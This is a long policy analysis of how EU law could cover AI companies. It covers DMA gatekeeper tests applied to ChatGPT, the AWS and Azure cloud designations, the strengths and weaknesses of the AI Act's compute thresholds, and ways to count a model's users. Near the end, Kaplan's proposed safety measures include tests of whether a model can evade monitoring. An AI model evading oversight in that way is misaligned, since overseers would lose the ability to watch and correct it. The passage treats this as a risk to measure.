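This route covers only companies that are already gatekeepers. If one of them uses a start-up's model in a designated service, only the gatekeeper has the duties.

The DMA's existing duties also don't cover every new practice. WhatsApp is a designated service, but when Meta adopted a policy that kept rival AI providers from reaching people through it, the European Commission turned to ordinary competition law. It opened a case in December 2025 and by April 2026 had twice notified Meta that it might impose interim measures. It is also using competition law to investigate Google's use of online content for AI. In the Commission's view, competition law has to deal with new behaviour that falls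 outside the DMA's duties.

It can also be unclear where a designated service ends. An AI-written summary at the top of Google's results is easy to treat as part of Google Search, but an assistant that people open inside a messaging app is harder to classify. If it qualified as a virtual assistant, the Commission might need to designate it separately from the messaging app, as it designated Messenger separately from Facebook, even if people could open the assistant only through that app.

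### Is a chatbot a virtual assistant?

EU legislators defined a virtual assistant as software that processes demands, tasks or questions and, based on them, "provides access to other services" or controls connected devices. The obvious examples at the time were Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri.

Any chatbot processes questions, but whether it gives access to other services depends on what its developer has connected to it. A chatbot probably qualifies if it books a hotel room or plays a song through another company's app, but probably not if it only writes answers. In October 2025 OpenAI began letting outside companies offer apps inside ChatGPT, though at first not to people in the EU.

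No company has notified the Commission of a virtual assistant that meets the thresholds, although Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant have been around for about a decade and some respondents to the review wanted them designated. This may be because only developers count as an assistant's business users. An assistant could have 100 million users in the EU who mostly set timers and ask about the weather, and still have fewer than 10,000 business users.

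The search engine category may be easier to apply. The DMA takes its definition from a 2019 EU law on fairness to businesses that use platforms. That law describes a search engine as a "digital service", whereas the DSA describes it as an "intermediary service". The main objection to ChatGPT's DSA designation, that it may not be an intermediary, is therefore much weaker under the DMA. It would still be hard to treat answers the model generates from its training alone as searches of websites.

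OpenAI's duties would depend partly on ChatGPT's category. If ChatGPT were classed as a search engine, OpenAI would have to share search data with rivals and offer fair terms to the businesses that use ChatGPT. If it were classed as a virtual assistant, OpenAI would have to let other companies' products work with the same features as its own products do. In either category, OpenAI couldn't rank its own products more favourably than similar ones from other companies.

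### OpenAI under the numerical test

The table applies the DMA's thresholds to OpenAI using financial years up to 2025, the last complete one. It assumes that OpenAI's financial year is the calendar year.

| Condition | ChatGPT as a search engine | ChatGPT as a virtual assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the category | Probably, when it searches the web | Unknown |
| €7.5 billion EU turnover in each of three years | Unmet | Unmet |
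| €75 billion market value in the last year (the alternative to turnover) | Met | Met |
| Same service in at least three member states | Met | Met |
| 45 million monthly end users in 2025 | Met | Met |
| 10,000 EU business users in 2025 | Probably met | Unknown |
| Both user thresholds in 2023, 2024 and 2025 | Unmet | Almost certainly unmet |

OpenAI fails the turnover test because its revenue is too recent. Press reports put its worldwide revenue for 2024 at about $3.7 billion, so its EU revenue that year can't have reached €7.5 billion. It passes the market-value test, as ByteDance did. OpenAI isn't listed, but investors valued it at $157 billion in October 2024 and $500 billion a year later. Any reasonable average for 2025 is well above €75 billion.

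OpenAI's DSA figures are a good guide to how many end users ChatGPT search would have under the DMA's search engine count, since both laws count people who make queries. ChatGPT search averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the six months to September 2025. Even if nobody had used it in the rest of 2025, the average for the year would have been 60 million. The same calculation for April to September 2026 gives an average of at least 93 million for 2026.

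ChatGPT search had too few users in 2024 for that year to count towards the DMA's three-year presumption. OpenAI launched the feature that October and reported an average of 41.3 million users for the six months to March 2025. Even if all of that use had fallen before the end of December, the average for 2024 would have been only about 21 million. The presumption therefore can't apply to ChatGPT search before the end of 2027. OpenAI would have to notify the Commission by the end of February 2028, and the DMA's main duties would begin around November of that year.

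It is unclear whether ChatGPT search has enough business users to meet the DMA's threshold. A search engine that indexes the whole web easily meets it, because every business with an indexed site counts as a business user. But ChatGPT search relies partly on outside search providers, and OpenAI could argue that sites in another company's index aren't its own business users.

The result could be quite different if ChatGPT were treated as a virtual assistant, because everyone who asks it a question would count, whether or not it searched the web. OpenAI doesn't publish an EU figure for this, but it must be at least as high as the search figure, so ChatGPT meets the threshold of 45 million monthly users for 2025 and 2026. It is hard to tell whether it did for 2024. OpenAI said in August 2024 that ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users worldwide. The threshold is a little under a quarter of that,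 which seems high for the EU's share, but a monthly count is larger than a weekly one.

OpenAI opened a store for custom GPTs in January 2024, and a company in the EU that publishes one for its customers might also count as a business user. A hobbyist wouldn't, because the DMA counts only those who act in a commercial or professional capacity. OpenAI hasn't said how many EU businesses have published custom GPTs or apps.

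If ChatGPT is a virtual assistant and met both user thresholds in 2024, 2025 and 2026, OpenAI would have to notify the Commission by the end of February 2027, a year earlier than for search. But OpenAI has to make the first assessment, and if it decides that ChatGPT isn't a virtual assistant, it probably won't notify. The public may then never see the user figures unless the Commission asks for them.

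ChatGPT now shows advertisements in Europe, so its advertising could become a further designated service. However, the DMA covers a company's advertising only if the company also provides another type of core platform service, so ChatGPT would first have to fit one of the other categories.

### Could the Commission designate OpenAI sooner?

The Commission could designate OpenAI on qualitative grounds without waiting for three years of figures, but the evidence would be mixed. ChatGPT search has about half as many users as Google Search, and TikTok was about half the size of Facebook and Instagram when the Commission designated it. Bing, which avoided designation, has fewer users than ChatGPT search.

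Size alone wouldn't determine whether ChatGPT is an important gateway for businesses. A hotel can reach the same travellers through Google or Booking.com, and a person can easily use two chatbots. ChatGPT also has weaker network effects than a social network, because it doesn't become much more useful when someone's friends join. But people who have built up years of conversations and personal settings may not want to start again elsewhere, and more apps inside ChatGPT would give developers and users a reason to stay.

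OpenAI looks like a more natural candidate for the DMA's unused, lighter regime for companies that aren't entrenched yet. The European Commission says it considers this option when it monitors candidates for qualitative designation. To use it, the Commission would have to forecast that ChatGPT's lead will last, and even a sensible forecast could easily be wrong.

### Should generative AI have its own category?

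Yasar and colleagues argued in 2023 that generative AI systems could become gateways for other AI-based services, and that the DMA might not cover them adequately. They proposed adding certain AI software to the list of core platform services and treating some of its developers as gatekeepers. They also wanted the gatekeeper duties reviewed to make sure those duties suited generative AI.

Many respondents to the Commission's consultation agreed that the law needed changing, though they wanted different things. Some asked for a new category that would cover both AI models and chatbots, and others for a wider definition of search engines. There were also proposals to make gatekeepers:

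- hand over chatbot histories or the parameters of their models
- license content from publishers on fair terms
- stop favouring their own AI services

The case for a new category is strongest for models that developers sell to other businesses. A company that builds a legal-advice tool on another company's model depends on that developer's prices and terms, and on the developer keeping the model available. But a model isn't a virtual assistant or a search engine, and customers of the tool who never use the developer's own chatbot aren't counted among the chatbot's users. The cloud category might cover a model that customers rent over the internet, because its definition includes any digital service that gives access to shared computing resources. Even then, the developer would need 45 million paying customers to meet the end-user threshold.

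The European Commission accepts part of this argument. It wrote that several layers of the AI industry have the features that led to the DMA, including economies of scale, network effects, vertical integration and the ability to connect many businesses with many end users.

A smaller group of respondents, including gatekeepers and their affiliates, urged caution. They said that AI companies compete strongly, that the sector lacks the structural problems of older digital markets, and that it is too new to know which rules it needs. These respondents have an obvious interest in the outcome, but the speed of change is a problem for a law about entrenched positions. ChatGPT search grew from 11 million to 186 million EU users in two years, in a market Google had dominated for two decades. That growth could mean the market is still open to newcomers, or that it has begun to tip towards ChatGPT.

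Many others thought the present rules would mostly be enough if the Commission enforced them strictly. They wanted outside AI services to have better access to operating systems and search data, and they wanted the Commission to designate the large cloud providers. The Commission's position is close to this. It plans to learn from the open cases before deciding whether it needs a market investigation into adding AI services to the list.

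Adding a new category would require an investigation, which can last 18 months, and then an amendment passed by the European Parliament and the member governments. The DMA itself took 21 months from proposal to signature. At the same pace, an investigation opened in January 2027 would lead to a new category in about April 2030, and the Commission would still have to designate companies under it. If the Commission instead investigated ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, starting on the same date, it could finish in 12 months, and the duties would apply from mid-2028.

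It therefore makes sense to try the existing categories first for chatbots. But they don't solve the problem for models sold to other businesses, and waiting would delay a solution further. Some of the proposed duties, such as requiring a gatekeeper to hand over its model's parameters, would also need care. Rivals could then run the model themselves, and there would be more copies to steal. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to protect them against theft.

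### Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services

Cloud computing has been on the DMA's list of core platform services from the start. In 2023 the major providers told the Commission that they didn't meet the thresholds, and none of them notified a cloud service.

Respondents to the 2026 review blamed the definitions of users, which count only paying customers as end users. The EU has roughly 33 million companies, so if each counted as one customer, a cloud provider that sold to all of them would still be 12 million short of the threshold of 45 million end users. A bank that runs its app for 20 million people on Amazon Web Services (AWS) would add one end user and, because it doesn't provide cloud services itself, no business users.

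On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened investigations, run jointly with the Dutch competition authority, into whether to designate AWS and Microsoft Azure anyway. On 25 June 2026 the Commission told both companies its preliminary view that it should designate them.

The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) sets out the reasons under the DMA's three criteria:

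- Both companies have a significant impact on the EU market, as their existing designations show. Their cloud services also have large turnovers, and their capacity and investment seem to have far outpaced those of competitors.
- AWS and Azure are the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU, and important gateways between businesses and their customers. They have vast user bases, large ecosystems and high switching costs.
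- Both have led the market for many years, so their positions appear entrenched and durable.

The European Commission's reasoning on gateways rests partly on AI. It found that AWS's and Azure's AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". AI is also increasing demand for cloud services, and the two providers appear to keep much of that extra demand within their own ecosystems. The announcement doesn't name the partnerships, but the best known are Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic.

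A company that wants a particular AI model could plausibly choose a cloud provider that offers it, move its data there and then find it expensive to leave. But if customers will change provider to get a better model, AI makes the leaders' positions less secure, which could count against the designation. The announcement gives no figures for how often either happens, and the final decisions will need them.

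It also uses "gateway" in a looser sense than the earlier cases did. A shop that left Amazon's marketplace would lose access to Amazon's customers, but a shop whose website runs on AWS could move to another provider and keep all of its own. It depends on AWS because moving is slow and expensive, not because AWS controls access to its customers. Legislators put cloud computing on the list, so they presumably meant this kind of dependence to count, but no court has considered the question yet.

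### Objections and the final decision

Amazon told Foo, in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*, that the preliminary view ignored how many cloud services European customers can choose from, and that the DMA would overlap with the Data Act, an EU law that already regulates cloud services. The laws do overlap, as the Data Act gives customers the right to switch providers and bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. But the Data Act applies to cloud providers in general, while the DMA is meant to add duties for the few that other businesses can't easily avoid.

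Microsoft complained that the Commission was ignoring "the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini", Google's AI model. This objection is more awkward for the Commission because it relies on the Commission's own reasoning about AI. If customers choose a cloud service based on its AI tools, a provider with its own leading model is an important competitor, and imposing duties on only two of the three largest providers could help the third. But Azure could still be a gateway, and the Commission could answer the objection by investigating Google Cloud as well.

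The Commission aimed to finish within 12 months, by 18 November 2026. In early October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission had drafted a decision and planned to designate both services in November. On 30 November, *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure als Gatekeeper zusätzliche Pflichten auferlegen* (Dobler, 2026) still described the new duties as something the Commission wanted to impose. According to *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026), two unnamed sources told Reuters that the designations were coming, but the Commission had not confirmed them by 6 December.

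If the Commission designates both services in December 2026, they must comply by June 2027. AI developers that rent computing power from them would benefit, for instance by getting easier access to their own data and facing fewer obstacles to leaving. The designations wouldn't make OpenAI or Anthropic a gatekeeper.

It isn't clear how well the DMA's duties fit cloud computing. Legislators wrote many of them with consumer platforms in mind, and the main duty to make products work together covers only operating systems and virtual assistants. The Commission therefore opened a third investigation in November 2025 into whether the duties can deal with cloud problems such as poor interoperability, restricted access to data, bundled services and one-sided contracts. It is due to report by May 2027, about a month before AWS and Azure would have to comply, and may propose changes to the duties.

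## How do compute triggers work, and what do they miss?

A compute threshold can apply to a model that nobody outside its developer has used, which is a large part of its appeal for safety law. By contrast, a company can't cross the DMA's thresholds until tens of millions of people have used its service for three years. Developers can also estimate a model's training compute in advance, so a law can require them to have protections against theft in place before the model exists.

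Compute is also hard to hide or manipulate. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer could lower its model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable. Using less compute with the same training method, however, produces a weaker model. A cloud provider can check how many chips a customer rents, and for how long, without learning anything about the model's design or data.

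When legislators chose the number, compute tracked capability fairly closely. The compute behind notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and by mid-2024 only a handful of models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, were thought to be above 10^25 operations. The EU's threshold therefore covered roughly the models that worried people at the time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26, which no developer had officially reported reaching by July 2024. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but some US states later adopted the same number.)

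### Estimating the compute in a training run

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it processes tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a "dense" model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. The standard estimate is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from two steps. To predict the next token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter then takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four.

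Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 110 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (1.1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9.9 × 10^24 operations, which is 1% below the AI Act's threshold.

Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token. Only those parameters count in the formula, so a model with a trillion parameters that uses 110 billion per token would have about the same compute total as the dense one.

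The developer can check the result against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their actual speed and the running time. Chips usually run well below their rated speed. At 40% of rated speed, about 2,500 Nvidia A100s would need a year to reach 10^25 operations.

For a model this close to the threshold, the result depends on what counts as training. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, the total includes the compute used for all work to improve the model before release, such as pre-training (the large initial run), generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. If fine-tuning added 5% to the example, the total would be 1.04 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply.

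Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and that developers do it so often that recalculating the total each time would be a burden. They also suggested that the Act refer to "operations" instead of "floating-point operations", so that changing the type of arithmetic wouldn't affect whether the law applies.

### Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act

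The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways for a general-purpose model to enter the systemic-risk tier. The model can have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or the Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

The European Commission's *Article 52* contains the procedure, much of which resembles the DMA's. Both laws use the same wording to let a company submit, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its case is "exceptionally" different.

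| Step | DMA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | Turnover or market value, plus three years of user numbers | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute |
| Notification | Within two months of meeting the thresholds | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it |
| Ground for rebuttal | The circumstances in which the service operates | The model's specific characteristics |
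| Commission's deadline for answering a rebuttal | 45 working days, longer with an investigation | None in Article 52 |
| Designation below the threshold | After a market investigation | On the Commission's initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel |
| Later reassessment | On request after a substantial change, and at least every three years | On request, at the earliest six months after designation |
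| Changing the threshold | New legislation | A delegated act |

Some of the differences between the AI Act and the DMA suit AI safety. A developer usually knows its compute budget in advance, so the two-week notification period can start before training has finished, or perhaps before it has begun. Article 51 also classifies a model above the threshold directly, whereas a company has no gatekeeper duties under the DMA until six months after the Commission designates it.

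The AI Act also lets a company argue about the risk itself, while recital 23 of the DMA limits companies to arguments about the numerical criteria. An AI developer has to show that its model doesn't present systemic risks, so it could submit the results of safety tests. The Commission rejects the rebuttal if the evidence is too weak. It is unclear how strong the evidence must be, but since the Act's wording is so similar to the DMA's, EU judges may well look to the TikTok case, where the General Court required a "high degree of plausibility".

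Under Article 52, providers can request reassessment if the Commission designated their model individually and they have "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, they must wait another six months before asking again. The article doesn't mention reassessment for models that are in the tier because of their compute, so a developer whose rebuttal fails has no explicit route to try again when better evidence appears.

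A developer may have to notify the Commission of a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, because the duty applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, and compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations matches the best in the world on standard tests, then on a plain reading its developer has two weeks to report it. The DMA has no such duty for companies below its thresholds. The AI Act's duty depends on developers testing their models and admitting what they find, although the Commission can designate a model if it discovers that the developer should have reported it.

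EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change these provisions. The Commission's online edition, which marks all amendments up to 27 July 2026, shows none in either article. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as simplification measures that keep the law's main provisions. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers, which began days after 27 July, include restricting a model's access to the EU market.

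### Does compute still track capability?

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. This weakens the case for a threshold of 10^26. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, clarified that the total includes training after the initial run.

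California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. SB 53 also has a revenue test for some duties. A model can evidently be among the best in the world and stay below the compute threshold. Kaplan thinks a developer might remain at the frontier without exceeding it in any single training run, and without slowing its research.

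"Most" allows for exceptions, though, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread, notes that the largest Claude models could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting the statement. If so, a law that covers any developer with at least one such model would still cover Anthropic. But if the duties applied only to models above the threshold, they would miss some of Anthropic's capable smaller models.

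The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is at five times the EU threshold but half the American one. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. That would cover more of its own models and probably more of its competitors'.

Kaplan's figures also suggest that the old growth trend is a poor predictor of training compute. Heim and Koessler placed the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 operations in 2024. At fourfold growth a year, that range would have reached roughly 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 by December 2026, well above what Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. Outsiders had typically overestimated the compute behind Claude. So although a cloud provider may be able to verify a training run, the public apparently can't estimate its compute well from the finished model.

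Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in capability. The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* likewise attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to algorithms. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who considers gains in compute efficiency a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

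Even moderate efficiency gains soon make a fixed compute threshold out of date. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year (an invented rate). Matching a model that originally took 10^26 operations to train would take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below the EU's threshold.

Progress in training methods may have sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. They found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The data don't separate better methods from extra compute, so this evidence is only suggestive.

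### Capability gained after pre-training

Developers now also get much of a model's capability from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it does well. The table gives some of the figures 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's article. Lower loss is better, but losses are comparable only between models from the same company. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

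| Model | Loss after pre-training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two models had almost the same loss after pre-training. o3 also beat GPT-4.5, which had a clearly lower loss. A threshold based on pre-training alone could therefore cover the weaker model and miss the stronger one.

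This makes Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training look dated. They accepted that later improvements could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but thought them unlikely to let a model skip several generations. The recital's broader count is better, but it counts all operations equally, even though one used for reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than one used for pre-training.

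Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows the best score on Epoch's capabilities index rising almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. The timing fits the figures for o1 and o3, but it doesn't prove that these changes caused the speedup.

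Reasoning models also use more compute each time someone runs them, and no training threshold counts that. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) writes that some recent models keep improving with more compute per task, even far beyond the most they used on a task during training. A company with a large budget could therefore get a model to do more dangerous work than the developer saw in its tests. Tillman expects this to make dangerous capabilities much harder to evaluate, which is a problem for any law that relies on evaluation as its second step.

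Compute triggers can also miss small models that learn from large ones. Suppose a developer uses a model with 500 billion active parameters to write a trillion tokens of training data for a smaller model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 10^24 operations to the smaller model's total, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The large model might have taken 10^26 operations to train. Recital 111 mentions the generation of synthetic data, but not the training of the model that generates it.

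### How defenders of compute thresholds can reply

Defenders of compute triggers usually argue that compute only has to work as a first filter, which is how Heim and Koessler recommended using it. Heim and Koessler also warned that pre-training might become less important, though they expected the change to be gradual.

This is a good answer when the threshold covers a harmless model, since the developer can run some tests and ask for an exemption. It is much less convincing for a dangerous model below the threshold, because later evaluation can't correct the mistake if nobody has to evaluate the model. The AI Act partly deals with this by requiring developers to report highly capable models of any size and by letting the European Commission designate individual models, based on factors including test results, user numbers and access to tools. But the Commission has to know that the model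 exists, and the scientific panel can alert it to a public model more easily than to one that a company uses only internally.

Legislators expected the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improved, and the Commission can update it by delegated act, which is much easier than amending the DMA. But deciding which way to move it is difficult. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, so the threshold should move with the frontier. It should rise if developers use more compute each year, but it may have to fall if they reach the frontier with less.

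Lowering the compute threshold would bring the Commission many more notifications, mostly about models that are nowhere near the frontier. Heim and Koessler roughly estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, counting only the computing for the final training run. On the same basis, 10^24 would have cost about $700,000, which many start-ups and some universities could afford.

Compute may also remain useful as a trigger for longer than Kaplan's figures suggest, because many algorithmic improvements help large training runs most. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Developers with little compute gain less from the same discovery, so compute still helps to distinguish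 the leading developers from the rest.

Nesov argues that if Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and methods discovered since then are about three times as efficient, training a model that capable would still take about 10^26 operations, or ten times the EU's threshold. Both the operation count and the efficiency gain are guesses.

Alternatives to compute triggers have problems too. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, and commit not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心's report on the article, loss would also be easy to manipulate, because customers don't pay for low loss and a developer could make the figure look worse at almost no cost. A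 limit on loss could also lead companies to use heavy reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers riskier.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions are closer to the risks that safety law is meant to address. However, nobody can score a model's capabilities before training it, so a law that has to apply early would still need something like compute.

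### Why compute says little about market power

Training compute reflects how a developer made a model, but the developer's market power depends on whether businesses later build on the model, whether they could switch to another, and whether the developer can raise prices or change terms without losing them as customers.

The AI Act puts two models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations each in the same tier, even if the companies that made them have very different power over their customers. One company might sell access to its model through an assistant with 100 million users and thousands of connected businesses, while the other publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download and run. The second company has little power to dictate terms, because its customers can keep using their copies whatever it does next.

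Compute is most closely linked to market power through money, because a large training run shows that a developer has access to funds. The DMA somewhat similarly treats turnover and market value as signs of financial strength. But 10^25 operations cost $7 million in 2024, only about a thousandth of the DMA's turnover threshold, so many companies without market power could afford them.

Better algorithms weaken even this link, since they let a company train a competitive model with less compute. The total compute a company controls may be a better indicator of its position than the compute used to train any one model. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments and synthetic data as well as for the final training run. A company with ten times its rivals' chips could try many more ideas and serve many more customers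 without ever training a model above 10^26 operations.

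## Which AI laws already use user counts or revenue?

The AI Act already uses one of the DMA's numbers, 10,000 business users. The Act's Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the European Commission must consider when it decides whether a model below the compute threshold belongs in the systemic-risk tier. Five concern the model itself, including its training data and benchmark results, and two concern its reach. According to Holistic AI's *Annex XIII*, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end users, but the annex sets no threshold for them.

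This presumption is much weaker than the DMA's, which makes a company a gatekeeper unless the company rebuts it. A model with 10,000 business users meets only one of seven criteria. Its provider doesn't have to report the number, and it has no extra duties unless the Commission designates the model after an overall assessment.

The same number is also easier to reach in the AI Act, because Annex XIII counts registered businesses that have access to a model, whether or not they use it, while the DMA counts only active ones. Ten thousand is about 0.03% of the EU's companies. Most models that sell well to software developers could probably reach that number, so the presumption does little to distinguish the most important models from the rest. But a model that anyone can download without registering might have no registered business users, however many companies run it.

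It isn't clear whether the Commission could designate a model mainly because it is popular. Under Recital 111 of the Act, a model should count as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A homework helper with 50 million users that runs on an old model fits the recital but arguably not the definition. Because a recital can't override an article, its provider would have a reasonable case in court against designation.

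### The tier that negotiators dropped in 2023

The mismatch probably dates from the last months of negotiations on the Act, when user numbers mattered much more. In October 2023, Gulf News' *It's a similar tiered approach* reported that negotiators had provisionally backed extra rules for the largest AI systems, and compared the plan to the DSA's tiers. Unnamed people familiar with the talks said the plan would address concerns about powerful models without overburdening start-ups.

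Spain, which then chaired the meetings of EU governments, put a version in writing on 17 October, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It suggested some duties for all foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and more for "very capable" ones, which regulators would identify mainly by training compute. A separate tier would cover general-purpose AI systems "used at scale", meaning those with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Both figures were in square brackets to show that they were still open to negotiation.

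These are the DMA's user thresholds, but Spain joined them with "or" where the DMA has "and", so a system with 10,000 business customers and hardly any end users would have qualified. The note also borrowed openly from the DSA, proposing a register of approved outside testers modelled on the DSA's "trusted flaggers", organisations that report illegal content and whose reports platforms must handle first.

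Providers in the scale tier would have had to let these testers test their systems for weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They could have asked for an exemption by showing that their system didn't pose the risks that come with wide adoption. Spain also raised the possibility of extending the duties to smaller systems that turned out to be risky. The proposal had rough equivalents of the DMA's presumption, rebuttal and qualitative designation.

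Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), it argued that the danger comes from harmful capabilities, not from scale alone, though it accepted that known risks might become more likely to cause harm as more people use a system. Google said a model with few users could have serious effects if those users made decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people might use another model for trivial tasks. It added that people with bad intentions would look for a suitable tool whether or not it was popular.

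Google's point about bad intentions is right for deliberate misuse, but doesn't apply to harm that builds up through ordinary use. Its practical objections are stronger. User numbers change, and nobody knows them before release. One model can also run inside many other companies' products, which makes its users hard to count. Google rejected compute thresholds too and preferred performance tests, although it admitted that the field hadn't yet agreed on any. It had an obvious interest in avoiding a tier based on user numbers.

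Smaller European companies were also unhappy. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, objected to tying the law to specific metrics and proposed dividing models by openness instead. Developers who published their model, documentation of its risks and a guide to responsible use would have had no further duties, while those with closed models would have needed outside testing and audits. An open model could have stayed out of a higher tier even if it was very capable and very popular.

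By 28 November the scale tier had disappeared, but the business-user figure had become more important. A later note with the same title, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), proposed placing a model in the systemic-risk tier automatically if its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations or if it was available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The provider would then have had two weeks to notify the Commission and could have argued that its model was an exception.

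Negotiators dropped the second automatic route when they reached a deal in early December. Fortune (2023) reported that business and end users were now among the factors the Commission could consider when designating a model, and that experts thought only GPT-4 would automatically qualify under the compute threshold. Negotiators may have made the change because a threshold of 10,000 business users would have covered many ordinary commercial models, including some from start-ups. The November draft treated "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as a separate ground for classification, so the wording in Recital 111 looks like a leftover from that draft.

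### How could a regulator count a model's users?

The AI Act requires the Commission to consider reach but doesn't specify how to measure it. The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts to study the question. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers whose programs send requests to the model, but not people who only read AI-written articles or have AI spam filters. They argue that counting indirect contact would put practically every internet user within reach of the major models.

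The definition is narrower than the DSA's, which counts people who only see a platform's content. The narrower definition suits a chatbot, because people have to enter something to get an answer. But it leaves out some people a model could badly affect, such as job applicants whose CVs an employer runs through it.

Röttger and colleagues propose a different count for each way of using a model:

- In an app or website with accounts, the company counts registered users who send more than a set number of requests to the model in a month.
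- If people can use the app or website without an account, the company counts internet addresses instead. This is less accurate because one person can have several.
- Where other software connects to the model through an application programming interface (API), the company counts the account holders who send requests.

Counting API accounts can give a figure far below the number of users, because a single account may belong to a company with millions of customers. The paper therefore proposes that whoever runs an app should report its users, even if another company developed the model. A regulator would then add up the figures for each model.

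Suppose a model has 3 million users in its developer's own app and 2,000 API customers, one of which runs a language-learning app with 6 million users. The model appears to have about 3 million users based on the developer's figures alone, but about 9 million once that customer reports its users.

Adding reports together also counts some people twice. If 2 million people use both apps, the model has about 7 million users and the regulator's total is 29% too high. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect overall. The effect may be larger for the most popular models, which people can use through a chatbot, an office program and a search engine on the same day.

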